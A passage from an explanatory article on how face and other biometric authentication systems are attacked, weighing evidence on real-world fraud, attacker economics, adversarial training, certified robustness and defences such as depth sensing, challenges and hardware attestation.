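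They also describe how Facebook filters spam through several layers of software. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful, so an attack that beats only the neural network would fail. The sender also does not receive an immediate answer, so he cannot easily tell which change helped.

A real attacker picks the method that achieves his aim with the least money and effort, and a sensible defender deals with the most likely threats first. Researchers usually measure an attack's effort by the number of queries, but a 2021 contest in evading a phishing detector suggests that this misses much of the work. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed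 team was the first, so the lower query count may have taken many more hours of work. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

This evidence supports weaker conclusions about access control than the paper's title suggests. Neither the phishing detector nor the spam filter is a biometric system. The 9,000 pages also included only those the detector had classified with low confidence, so they would have excluded any page optimised well enough to be misclassified with high confidence. A bank has the same difficulty, because a successful impersonation looks like a normal login in its records. Apruzzese and colleagues' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". Later papers sometimes repeat the claim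 that they don't without adding evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), for example, cites them when it argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors.

Attackers can also optimise without gradients, as in the search for DeepMasterPrints, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that real adversaries might do the same. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews cases from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, some by criminals and some by testers. It finds that attackers typically start with a way to query the model an unlimited number of times. Phones prevent this by limiting attempts, but an online service may not.

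### Fraud against identity checks

There is little public information about biometric fraud. An expert interviewed by the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP says that such attacks are becoming more frequent, but that no precise data on the increase exist. The expert cites a well-known case from 2013, in which an ambulance service doctor in the state of São Paulo used silicone fingers to clock in for colleagues, who had helped to make them. In more recent cases, fraudsters used photos of other people to pass the face checks in banking apps and obtain loans. All of these attacks copied a real person's fingerprints or face.

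In the United States, the Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, issued an alert about deepfake fraud in November 2024. A deepfake is a picture, video or recording that AI has generated or altered to look or sound real. Haider, in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, summarises the warning signs. They include a customer who uses a third-party webcam plugin during a live check, and location or device data that do not fit the identity documents. FinCEN asks banks to put a common label on their reports of suspected deepfakes so that it can group them. The alert is good evidence that officials regard injection as a real method of fraud, but a list of warning signs doesn't reveal how common it is. (Haider works for a company that sells identity checks.)

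The necessary materials are cheap. In *The Living Dead*, Wang, Luo and Lau (2023) found black-market sellers asking $5 for a set of identity document photos with good portraits, and $300 for software and lessons in animating a face to get past a check. According to ID Tech Wire (August 2026), the news site Cybernews researched a toolkit that makes an Android phone pass off saved pictures or a video stream as the camera's own, but found no evidence of its widespread use against live services.

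Specialists have shown that a complete fraud is possible. In March 2026, ID Tech Wire's *RSAC Talk Demonstrated Working Exploits Against Live Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) reported that Jake Moore had opened a real bank account with AI-generated face images. Moore is an adviser at the security company ESET, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* (2026). We cannot tell from his demonstration how many criminals manage the same thing.

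Most of the available numbers come from companies that sell protection. Biometric Update's *Global fraud escalation drives new wave of biometric and continuous verification* covers a report by the research firm Liminal and the identity company Unico. The report classifies 45.8% of fraud cases as simple injection attacks, 30.9% as presentation attacks and 23.3% as advanced deepfakes or attacks with a manipulated monitor. These shares cover only detected fraud, and the categories do not separate optimised inputs from ordinary ones.

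The same article links 8,065 deepfake attempts at one institution to $347 million in verified losses. That would average about $43,000 per attempt, including failed ones, so the two figures probably cover different things.

Criminals can also avoid the biometric check. Some phone malware waits until the owner has logged in and then makes payments from the owner's device. Even a perfect matcher would not stop this attack, because the rightful user has already passed the check. SC Media's *Mobile banking trojans expand capabilites; 66% now allow full device takeover* (2026) reports that 25 of the 34 malware families studied by Zimperium, a company that sells phone security, can control the whole device. It gives this share as 66%, but 25 out of 34 is 74%, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

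### Where false data can enter

Two testing specialists described the entry points for injection attacks at the 2026 conference of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in and certifies products. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports their talk. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, named three points:

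- the feed from the camera
- the app or the device it runs on
- the connection between the app and the remote service that makes the decision

He also divided the methods into six groups. In four, the attacker uses a modified or fake capture device, such as a program that poses as a camera. In the other two, a real camera takes a picture and the attacker replaces it afterwards. Allgrove says emulators, which imitate a phone in software, "mostly don't work" against systems that check for injection.

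Responsibility for these points is unclear. Allgrove said that suppliers disagree about which parts of the process they must protect, and some consider the data outside their scope once the app has processed them. A bank could therefore buy a good liveness check and still have an unprotected connection behind it. Tests for presentation attacks do not cover this weakness, and separate standards for testing injection attacks are recent.

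### Eight apps and five software kits

In November 2026, the security researchers Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo published an eight-month study of biometric checks on Android phones. Laskov (2026), in *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it*, reports that they examined eight banking and fintech apps and five software kits, the ready-made components that developers build into such apps. The researchers could demonstrate at least one bypass for each app and kit.

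Strike's *DEFCON 34*, a first-hand account by one of the two researchers, describes the project as they submitted it to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, after more than six months of work. At that stage, the project covered seven targets among banking and fintech apps that they had permission to test, eight liveness frameworks, and four families of software kits. These totals differ from Laskov's, perhaps because the project grew or the researchers counted differently. The account confirms the kind of products they tested, but the finding that every product failed comes from Laskov's summary of their later talk.

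All eight apps failed, but the sample is small. Even if the researchers had picked the apps at random, the result would be compatible with a true share of vulnerable apps as low as 63%. Laskov gives no success rates and does not say whether the fault lay in a matcher, a liveness check or the surrounding software.

An attacker can bypass a biometric check without deceiving any model. TechRadar's *Over half of Android and iOS banking apps have serious security flaws* reports that an automatic scanner from the security company Ostorlab got past the biometric login in 35.1% of the Android banking apps it examined. A flaw that a scanner can exploit is most likely in how the app handles the result of a check, so a more robust recognition model would not fix it.

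The expense of two specialists working for eight months is large for breaking into one account, but small if the bypass works on a kit that many banks have built into their apps. The economic objection is therefore weakest where many services share the same component.

### Does a fake still have to fool the models?

Defenders of the research reply that a face swap fails unless the matcher and the liveness check both accept it. There is some evidence that this is a real obstacle. Stephanie Schuckers, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and the other speaker at the FIDO conference, is testing face-swap apps. One app produced a video in which every frame matched the target person. Another app's video looked convincing at a glance, but none of its frames matched. She also said that in most standard collections for training detectors, the majority of fakes did not match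 the person they were supposed to imitate.

But this reply supports work on liveness checks and fake detectors more than work on matchers. A matcher that accepts a good swap has made no error, just as when it accepts a printed photo. The detector has to stop the swap, so developers need to know how often it fails against someone trying to deceive it.

The matcher offers even less protection when the account is in the name of a person who does not exist. The fraudster can make both the portrait on the false document and the video of the face, so the two really do match. The bank has to recognise the document or the video as false to stop him.

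### What happens when the easy methods stop working?

The economic argument can also be turned against the critics. An attacker's expected profit per attempt is

profit = p × V − c

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of what he gains and c is the cost of the attempt. Suppose that access to an account is worth $1,000. In this invented example, a plain face swap costs $20 and succeeds 20% of the time, for an expected profit of $180. An optimised fake costs $200, mostly in skilled labour, and succeeds 30% of the time, for a profit of $100. The attacker chooses the plain swap.

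If the bank installs a better detector, the plain swap succeeds only 1% of the time and loses the attacker $10 per attempt on average. The optimised fake still succeeds 25% of the time and earns $50. The attacker may switch to optimisation, move to another bank or turn to malware. Criminals rarely optimise today, but that is weak evidence of what they would do against a better defended system. If somebody sells the optimisation as a finished tool for $30 per attempt, the profit from the optimised fake rises to $220 per attempt.

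Suppliers of defences say that tools have already become much easier to get. In a report covered by Biometric Update's *Fraud accompli*, iProov, which sells liveness checks, says that creating a synthetic identity in 2014 took extensive expertise and special equipment. An industry count in Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity blends real and fake data to enable fraud* lists 127 face-swap tools, 91 virtual cameras and 10 emulators. These sources have an interest in a growing threat, but the black-market prices and the Cybernews toolkit also suggest that tools are easier to get. The tools they list make fakes or deliver them, and none is described as optimising an input against a matcher. Few criminals will pay for anything more as long as cheap fakes work.

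The optimised attack in the example is unattractive because skilled labour is expensive, but AI could make that labour cheaper. Zimperium says that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make it easier for malware developers to work out how a banking app functions. This claim concerns the software around the matcher. No public case appears to document AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks largely by themselves, running such frauds or optimising inputs for criminals. That is weak reassurance, because banks seldom publish details of successful attacks. Threat estimates that assume skilled attackers are scarce may go out of date quickly.

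### A cheap attack that somebody optimised

An attacker can combine optimisation with an ordinary fake by adding an optimised change to the fake. Some of the attacks on voice checks described earlier do this when they alter synthetic speech to hide its traces from a detector. Cao and colleagues did something similar with faces, lighting printed portraits with coloured light chosen to make a liveness check accept the print as a live person. The lamp and tripod cost less than $38.

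On a research model, printed portraits in ordinary light passed the liveness check 7% of the time. Under coloured light chosen by the researchers, in the best arrangement, 96% passed the check and 88% got through the whole recognition system. The researchers found the colours without gradients, using only the model's yes-or-no outputs. In simulation, the search took an average of about 24,000 queries per picture, far more than a bank should allow. But one colour also worked on many other portraits, with up to 87% getting through the whole system. A criminal who knew that colour would need only a lamp and a photo, and wouldn't have to compute anything. Asking whether "real attackers" use gradients tends to obscure this possibility.

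The attack did much worse on two commercial liveness checks, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 photos taken under light of randomly chosen colours. This is partly because commercial systems reject many pictures for other faults, such as unusual lighting or a missing border around the face. Without results for the same prints in ordinary light, it is unclear whether the colour helped. The researchers had not optimised the attack for these products, so a determined attacker might do better.

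The survey of industry staff mentioned earlier comes from the same paper. Of 40 people, 78% considered visible attacks more harmful than restricted ones, which keep their changes to an image small, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. Everyone agreed that low equipment cost was a main factor in an attack's threat. Half said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. These answers fit the economic objection well, but the evidence is weak because the researchers recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them descriptions of the attacks, including the researchers' own, before asking for ratings. More than half still thought that the harm from restricted attacks should not be underestimated, and wanted products to withstand both kinds.

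## Can the recognition model itself be made robust?

Developers can make a matcher much harder to fool with small changes to an image file. The usual method is to train it on adversarial examples, but matchers trained this way have rejected legitimate users far too often for a login. Other methods prove that small changes cannot alter the decision, or try to detect or remove the changes. None of the studies below shows that its method stops an attacker wearing patterned glasses or a printed mesh.

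### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives the right answers on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give the right answer even on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within a set limit. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark for the robustness of face matchers, write this as a min-max problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another. In simplified notation:

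minimise over w: the average over all training pictures x of [ the maximum over δ of loss(x + δ, y, w) ]

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here w stands for the weights and y for the person in the picture, and the loss is large when the network names somebody else. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In RobFR, the computer proceeds as follows:

1. It takes a batch of training pictures.
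2. It attacks each picture with the gradient method described earlier, in nine steps. Each step moves the pixel values by 1 on the scale of 0 to 255, and no value may end up more than 8 from the original.
3. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures.
4. It takes the next batch and attacks the adjusted network afresh, because the old adversarial examples may no longer work.

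Each round takes nine gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weights, so training costs roughly ten times as much as usual.

A matcher must also handle people who do not appear in the training data, so the developer trains the network with an extra final layer, then discards that layer and keeps the part that produces embeddings. The extra layer has one set of weights for each person in the collection, and the loss measures whether it picks the right person. The attacks in step 2 try to make it pick the wrong one. The developer hopes that a network that resists these attacks will also give stable embeddings for a new customer, but the formula does not guarantee this.

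### What RobFR found

Yang and colleagues tested 15 ordinary face matchers, nine matchers with defences, and two commercial services. Six of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training. For each matcher they had a copy of, they searched for the smallest change that would make an attack succeed.

With a standard iterative attack, impersonating somebody on the ordinary matchers took a median change of between 0.8 and 1.4 per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. On the adversarially trained matchers it took between 10 and 13, which is above the limit of 8 used in training. Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change used in training, so the gain was smaller when the attacker limited the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any one value. The attacker then needed a change only about three to five times as large as on a comparable ordinary matcher.

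ArcFace and CosFace, two of the most accurate methods of the time, were not substantially harder to fool than less accurate ones. The size and design of the network mattered more, and the small networks that suit devices with little computing power were the easiest to fool.

Against 14 of the 15 ordinary matchers, a white-box attacker needed a smaller change to impersonate somebody than to avoid recognition. In a master's thesis, *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, Mahmoudifar (2026) also found white-box impersonation easier than avoiding recognition. When the RobFR attacks had to transfer from a surrogate model, impersonation was harder than avoiding recognition. Keeping the matcher secret may therefore hinder impersonation more than it hinders avoiding recognition.

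To attack the commercial services, the researchers made adversarial examples on four open matchers and submitted them as files. At each step of the optimisation, they covered four small squares around features such as the eyes and nose so that the change would not depend on one region of the face. Microsoft's service accepted 65.0% of the impersonations and failed to recognise the right person in 76.7% of the attempts to avoid recognition. Tencent's service resisted the attacks better, but not reliably enough for the researchers to consider it safe.

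These figures describe the services of 2020. The researchers set the thresholds for the best accuracy on a standard photo collection, and a bank would choose much stricter ones. The 65% therefore probably overstates how often the attack would have worked at a login, but it shows that a large company's matcher had no effective protection against transferred examples.

### The cost to rightful users

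On the same photo collection, the ordinary matchers were 98.2% to 99.7% accurate, and the adversarially trained ones were 85.0% to 91.3% accurate. At 91.3%, a matcher gets about one pair in 11 wrong.

The loss is much worse at the thresholds that authentication needs. Kim and colleagues included four adversarially trained matchers from the RobFR library in the tests of their non-adaptive attack. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, these four rejected between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs. Three ordinary matchers rejected only about 0.3% of genuine pairs from the same collection, at an even lower FMR.

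If the owner's attempts were independent, she would fail all five about half the time on a phone that used the worst of the four, and about 2.6% of the time on one that used the best. Even 2.6% is high for something she does dozens of times a day. An FMR of 0.1% is also ten times the US federal limit and a thousand times Apple's figure for Face ID. A stricter threshold would reject her even more often.

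Some of this gap may have other causes. The ordinary matchers learned from different photo collections, and adversarial training on a larger collection might do better, though it would take ten times the usual computation. But some loss of accuracy would plausibly remain, because a network that must ignore every small pattern an attacker could change can no longer use those patterns to tell similar people apart.

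### Proving that small changes have no effect

An adversarially trained matcher may still fail against a better search than the one used in training. Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the decision. One common approach is to design the network so that a small change to the picture can move the embedding only a limited distance:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖δ‖

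Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes, and L is a constant that follows from the design. Suppose the attacker's embedding is at distance D from the victim's, and the matcher accepts anything within distance T. The change can bring him closer by at most L × ‖δ‖, so the matcher is certain to reject him as long as

‖δ‖ < (D − T) / L

In the earlier invented example of an attack on a picture of 112 by 112 pixels, the attacker's unaltered face scored 0.05 and the threshold was 0.30. For embeddings of length 1, these scores correspond to distances of D = 1.378 and T = 1.183. If L is 1, the proof covers changes up to a length of 0.195. A change of that length, spread evenly over the picture's 37,632 pixel values, alters each value by about a quarter of a step on the scale of 0 to 255. The attack changed each value by two steps, for a total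 length of about 1.5, so the proof would not have covered it.

A pair of glasses is much further outside the guarantee. The frames in the 2016 experiment covered about 6.5% of the picture, which here would be about 2,400 values. If the printed pattern changes each value by half the full range, the length of the total change is about 25, more than 120 times what the proof covers. To cover glasses, a proof would have to allow any colours within the area of the frames, which is a different guarantee from one that allows slight changes across the whole picture.

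The proof shows only that the matcher will make the same decision about similar pictures as it does about the starting picture, even if that decision is wrong. If it wrongly accepts the starting picture, it will wrongly accept similar ones too.

### A certified matcher that accepted the wrong faces

Kim and colleagues generate a new face, so their attack has no original picture to measure changes against. They compared the four adversarially trained matchers with a certified one by Paik and colleagues, all at an FMR of 0.1%. The attacker first used the similarity scores that the matcher returned for 100 reference faces, then tried again without those scores. The ranges in the table cover synthetic faces with five characteristics, such as looking male.

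| Matcher | Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected | Synthetic faces accepted, with scores | Synthetic faces accepted, without scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, PGD with ArcFace | 0.590 | 61% | 0% | 0.5% to 4.0% |
| Adversarially trained, PGD with CosFace | 0.484 | 72% | 0% | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| Adversarially trained, TRADES with ArcFace | 0.918 | 87% | 0% | 0.9% to 12.2% |
| Adversarially trained, TRADES with CosFace | 0.768 | 48% | 0% | 0.4% to 2.2% |
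| Certified | 0.231 | 16% | 76% to 91% | 12% to 39% |

(PGD is the training method described above, and TRADES is a variant that balances accuracy on clean pictures against stability under attack.)

The researchers suggest that the thresholds explain the difference. Ordinary matchers and the attacker's own matcher both give most pairs of strangers a score near 0. The certified matcher has a threshold similar to theirs, so its scores probably mean much the same as the attacker's own and help him place the target correctly. The adversarially trained matchers give strangers much higher scores. With a threshold of 0.918 and an FMR of 0.1%, one pair of strangers in a thousand scores above the threshold. An attacker who reads such scores as if they came from his own matcher reconstructs the wrong face.

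The last two columns support this explanation. The scores helped the attacker against the certified matcher, but against the other four he did better without them.

The zero success rates are still weak evidence that adversarial training makes a login secure. Attacks would also fail against a matcher that rejects everybody, and these four reject between about half and seven eighths of rightful users. With thresholds set for best accuracy, the matchers accepted 60% to 88% of genuine pairs. At those thresholds, the attack without scores succeeded 4% to 83% of the time, though the matchers also accepted 7% to 17% of ordinary strangers.

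The attacker in these tests also used an ordinary matcher to develop his attack. He could have downloaded one of RobFR's adversarially trained matchers for free, and its scores might have been closer to the target's. Such an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, might have done better.

Kim and colleagues also ran a more conventional attack that altered a real picture over 20,000 steps. It succeeded in 26% of cases against the certified matcher and in less than 4% against the others, but the changes were far larger than such certificates normally cover. The certificate was correct but did not apply to either attack, so the results do not contradict it.

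The same researchers also trained a matcher from scratch to work with a higher threshold. Their training method pulls each embedding towards the right person's and pushes it away from other people's. The attack with scores matched the target in 97% to 100% of cases on two ordinary matchers, but in only 2.5% to 15.5% on this prototype. They do not report how many rightful users the prototype rejects in that comparison, and again the attacker had not adapted to the new training method.

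### Detecting or removing the changes

A developer can also leave the matcher unchanged and add a defence in front of it. A detector rejects pictures that it classifies as altered. Purification processes every picture, for instance by blurring it slightly, to remove the attacker's changes while keeping the face recognizable.

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested both approaches. The organisers gave the teams pictures altered by ten known attacks, then tested the entries with four attacks, three of which were not among the ten.

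The best detector overall missed 0.19% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean ones. It was trained to recognise each of the ten attacks separately and added up its scores for them. Another team's detector wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the clean pictures but missed 8.7% of the altered ones.

Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If one login in 10,000 is an attack, the best detector would flag about 347 legitimate users for each attacker it catches. A service would have to give those users another way to log in, which an attacker could also use.

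The detectors had the most trouble with a simple grid of black lines across the face. The detector with few false alarms gave an altered picture a higher suspicion score than a clean one 99% of the time overall, but only 77% when the alteration was a grid. None of the ten attacks used in training looked like a grid.

In the other part of the contest, teams submitted whole matchers with built-in defences. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and the equal error rate on clean pictures, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally frequent.

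| Defence | Equal error rate, clean pictures | Impersonation, change computed on scaled copies | Impersonation, change in small patches | Avoiding recognition with a black grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 4.1% | 6.1% | 19.8% | 71% |
| Restoration by a neural network (better of two entries) | 12.9% | 10.9% | 13.9% | 73% |
| Adversarial training | 39.2% | 47.1% | 46.8% | 54% |

Simple blurring won, partly because its matcher was the most accurate to begin with. But its false match rate of 4.1% is about 400 times the US federal limit, far too high for a login. The adversarially trained entry was barely better than chance on clean pictures, so its result is poor evidence about adversarial training in general. Tremoço and colleagues also attribute that result partly to implementation details.

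### Attackers who know about the defence

The contest organisers prepared the altered pictures on a surrogate model, without reference to the defences that the teams would submit. An attacker who expects a blur can include it in his optimisation. If g is the blurring step, f the matcher and t a picture of the victim, he solves

maximise cos( f(g(x + δ)), f(t) )

Blurring replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of its neighbours, so an attacker can still calculate the model's gradients. The attacker's search then tends towards broad, smooth changes that the blur leaves intact. Designers of printed glasses meant to fool face recognition already prefer such patterns.

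An attacker can treat a detector in a similar way. If h(x + δ) is the detector's suspicion score and s(x + δ) the similarity to the victim, he can maximise

s(x + δ) − λ × h(x + δ)

where λ sets how much weight he gives to avoiding detection. If he has no copy of the detector, he can train a surrogate. Adding a detector gives him a second condition to meet. That may make the attack harder, but only an adaptive test can measure how much harder.

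Results in RobFR show how much the choice of attack matters. Compressing each picture as a JPEG file seemed to help against one iterative attack, but against a stronger attack the change needed for impersonation fell to 0.67 on the benchmark's scale, within the range of 0.39 to 0.71 for matchers with no defence. Randomly resizing and padding each picture did much better. The attacker needed a change of 2.02, within the range of 1.93 to 2.51 for adversarial training, and the matcher was still 99.4% accurate.

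That would be an excellent trade-off if it held up. However, a random transformation also makes the attacker's gradients unreliable, because the matcher receives a different image from the one used to calculate them. The attacker can correct for this by averaging over many random resizings, much as designers of physical attacks average over poses and lighting. A developer should test against such an attack before relying on the 2.02 figure.

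In a thesis, Mahmoudifar found that similar steps helped an ordinary matcher only partly. JPEG compression at quality 50 gave the best compromise between robustness and accuracy on unattacked images. Median filtering, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, preserved slightly more of that accuracy. Mahmoudifar warns that tests can overstate such gains when the attacks are not adapted to the defence.

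### Does robustness make authentication secure?

*Adversarial Robustness is Not Enough* (2022), a Belgian study, argues that leading methods make models more robust, as intended, but still fail to secure facial authentication. It evaluated adversarial training and Guided Complement Entropy, which trains a classifier to spread any confidence it doesn't place in the correct answer evenly over the wrong ones. It found that both methods have difficulty meeting two requirements.

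The defence must withstand physical adversarial examples, which an attacker adds to the scene in front of the camera. Most robustness methods instead defend against small changes to the digital input. But an attacker who controls the digital input does not need an adversarial example, because he can more easily submit a picture of the victim.

The defence must also keep working when developers adapt a model trained for one task to another, as they often do in practice. For example, they train a face matcher to name the people in a collection and then use it to compare strangers. Researchers, however, usually validate robustness on standard classification, where the list of possible answers is fixed. The study recommends that they evaluate new defences on applications where adversarial changes are a real security threat.

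The argument about digital input is convincing for a phone or a door but weaker for remote identity proofing. There, the picture may also have to pass a clerk's review or a liveness check, so a defence against small changes to files has some value.

Tests of face matchers do account for the reuse of models. Both RobFR, which predates the Belgian study, and the newer comparison by Kim and colleagues measured whether matchers accept or reject pairs of faces, rather than whether a classifier names the right person from a fixed list. The certified matcher's guarantee also applies directly to the decision to accept or reject. The remaining obstacle for face matchers is the number of rightful users that the robust ones turn away.

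There is much less evidence about defences against physical attacks. RobFR left out adversarial patches because their position, shape and size affect the results so much that a fair large-scale comparison is difficult. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it excludes the attacks that matter most at a sensor. The attacks in the 2025 contest and Mahmoudifar's thesis also altered digital files. The contest's black grid comes closest to an object in front of a face. All the defended matchers did badly against it, but it only prevented recognition and did not impersonate anybody.

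A developer could try to meet this requirement by including the physical attack in adversarial training. In step 2, the computer would optimise a pattern within the area of a pair of glasses, averaging over poses and lighting. This would take far more computation than the training in RobFR, and it might not protect against a mask of another shape, just as training on one kind of pixel change gave less protection against another.

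### Making the liveness check robust

A more robust matcher will still accept a good photo of the victim, so the liveness check has to reject it. Attackers can optimise against that check too, as the experiment with coloured light showed.

Adversarial training is simpler in one respect for a liveness check. The check has only two answers, live or fake, so the developer keeps the final layer. The difficulty is choosing which changes to train on. A coloured lamp can shift pixel values across the whole face by far more than 8 steps, so the limit used in RobFR would not cover it. The developer would have to include changes of lighting, paper, screens and masks in the search, and an attacker could still use a material the developer had left out.

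Defences for the matcher can also interfere with the liveness check. A blur that removes an attacker's fine changes may also remove the print texture that distinguishes a printed photo from a live face. The developer can avoid this by blurring only the copy that goes to the matcher, but then has to test the two models together, because an attacker needs one input that passes both, and testing each model alone does not show how hard that input is to find.

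RobFR and the comparison by Kim and colleagues tested matchers without a liveness check. The 2025 contest used error measures from the international standard for testing liveness checks, but its detectors looked for computed changes in a file. An ordinary printed photo contains no such changes, so a detector that performed perfectly in the contest could still accept a printed photo.

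## What can the rest of the system do when the model is fooled?

If developers cannot make the matcher robust without making it reject the rightful user, they can still design the system so that fooling the matcher is not enough to gain access. The attacker may also have to pass checks by other sensors, answer an unpredictable challenge, get false data past protected hardware, succeed within a few attempts and hold the victim's phone. Each safeguard stops only some attacks.

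### Depth and infrared sensing

Depth sensing stops printed photos, but it did not stop the 3D-printed meshes. *DepthFake* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can also use light to supply the depth that a photo lacks.

Many depth cameras project a fixed pattern of infrared dots. Where a dot appears in the infrared picture depends on how far away the surface is, so the camera can calculate the distance d from the dot's shift Δ:

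d = d₀Lf / (Lf − d₀Δ)

Here d₀ is a reference distance from the factory calibration, L is the distance between projector and camera, and f is the camera's focal length. Wu and colleagues did the calculation in reverse: they used a neural network to estimate the depth of the victim's face from one photo, then calculated how far each dot would shift on the real face. They covered the camera's own projector, put a printed photo in front of the camera and projected the shifted dots onto the photo. They also added an adversarial pattern to the print so that the liveness check on the colour image would accept it.

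The attack succeeded 79.4% of the time against liveness checks that used only depth, and 59.4% against checks that used depth and colour. Combining sensors helps because one object has to pass every check at once, but here adding colour prevented only about a quarter of the successful attacks. The researchers concede that they would have to extend the attack to defeat a system that also used infrared images.

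The attacker needs a camera of the same model to learn its dot pattern, and has to place a projector within about 5 cm of the target, which is easier at an unattended door than in a shop. Wu and colleagues recommend randomising the pattern. Face ID's pattern already differs from device to device, so an attacker could not learn the target's pattern from his own iPhone. The study did not test an iPhone.

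### Random challenges

Many online services ask the user to read out random digits or turn their head, because a video recorded in advance can't respond to a new request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, tested liveness services from six large vendors with deepfakes made from a single photo of the victim, and found that these requests added little security.

Most services checked the digits separately from the face, so the researchers could attach a synthetic voice reading the right digits to a video whose lip movements didn't match. For head movements, they joined clips of volunteers performing each action and put the victim's face on the result. None of the services checked whether consecutive frames were consistent with each other. One service compared the lip movements with the digits and rejected every mismatched video, but videos with the right lip movements could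 still fool it.

A challenge is harder to fake when the response depends on the shape of the face or eye. When a screen flashes light at a real face, the uneven surface reflects it unevenly, whereas paper and monitors do not. *Face Flashing* (2018) uses this difference to detect fakes. *Aurora Guard* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2019) combines a similar test with a check on the light itself. The researchers, most of whom work at Tencent, say that systems serving millions of people use the method.

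Other methods look for the screen's reflection in the eye. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (Guo, Wang and Lyu, 2022) describes a method that displays a pattern on the screen and searches for it on the cornea. The method needs no special camera and was evaluated in simulations. Biometric Update reports that Schuckers described a version at the FIDO Alliance's 2026 conference in which random shapes appear one after another. A deepfake then has to show the right shape in the eye at the right moment.

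In *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification*, Kably (2026) simulated how much delay would expose a deepfake. The user watches a moving target whose brightness varies. A real eye starts to follow the target after about 150 milliseconds, and the pupil narrows after about 290. A deepfake's responses are further delayed by the time it takes to render. The table gives the chance that a real response scores higher than a fake one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

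| Rendering delay | One challenge | Ten challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 50% | 49% |
| 25 ms | 72% | 97% |
| 50 ms | 95% | 100% |

Repeating the challenge helps only if there is some delay to detect. The simulation also assumes that the delay varies independently from one challenge to the next, but an attacker's computer may be consistently fast. Kably has not yet tested the method on people.

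Challenges do little against an attacker who responds in person. Kably points out that an attacker could watch a relayed copy of the challenge and answer it with their own eyes. An attacker wearing patterned glasses can also turn their head, blink and reflect light on request, but a mesh that covers the eyes might fail a reflection test.

The phone's movement is another source of evidence, since a person taking a selfie never holds the phone perfectly still. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) examines 375 motion recordings from 30 people but leaves real injection attacks for later work. An attacker who controls the phone might be able to falsify the motion data as well.

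### Isolated hardware and signed data

Malware that controls a phone's operating system could try to feed a prepared picture to the matcher. The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* counts a biometric system as secure only if such malware can neither read the raw data nor insert synthetic data. For its two stronger classes of biometrics, Android requires phone makers to capture and compare samples inside an isolated part of the device. Apple gives each built-in Touch ID sensor and its Secure Enclave a shared secret key at the factory. The main processor passes the encrypted scan from the sensor to the Secure Enclave but cannot read it, and a substitute scan would fail the check because the malware lacks the key.

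These protections have no effect on a false finger or a pair of patterned glasses, because the real sensor records them and sends the data through the proper channel.

A remote service cannot be sure that it is dealing with a real phone. Chen, Ma and Ma (2019), in *Biometric Authentication Under Threat*, built a circuit that converts a computer's video output into the signal of a phone camera, and connected it to an Android development board. Apps on the board received the video as if a camera had taken it. Liveness checks that look for traces of a filmed screen or print found none, because nobody had filmed one. Many apps tried to recognise the device by identifiers such as its serial number, but the researchers could get around this with a little work.

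Attestation replaces such identifiers with a digital signature. The device signs a statement about its manufacturer, its condition or its biometric sensor, and the service checks the signature. An attacker without a valid key cannot forge the statement. Temoshok and colleagues accept attestation, authentication of a known sensor, and testing as ways to detect emulators and compromised devices. They recommend attestation for systems used by federal staff and contractors but leave it optional elsewhere.

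Attestation can stop a fake phone or a virtual camera, but it cannot show that the face in front of a genuine camera is real. It also fails if the attacker extracts a signing key or tampers with a component that the attestation does not cover.

### What a limit on attempts achieves

The US guidelines recommend that fewer than 7% of presentation attacks succeed in testing. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, in five attempts and about 52% in ten. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that critics think the error rate for fakes should be closer to 1%. At that rate, the chance would be 4.9% in five attempts and 9.6% in ten.

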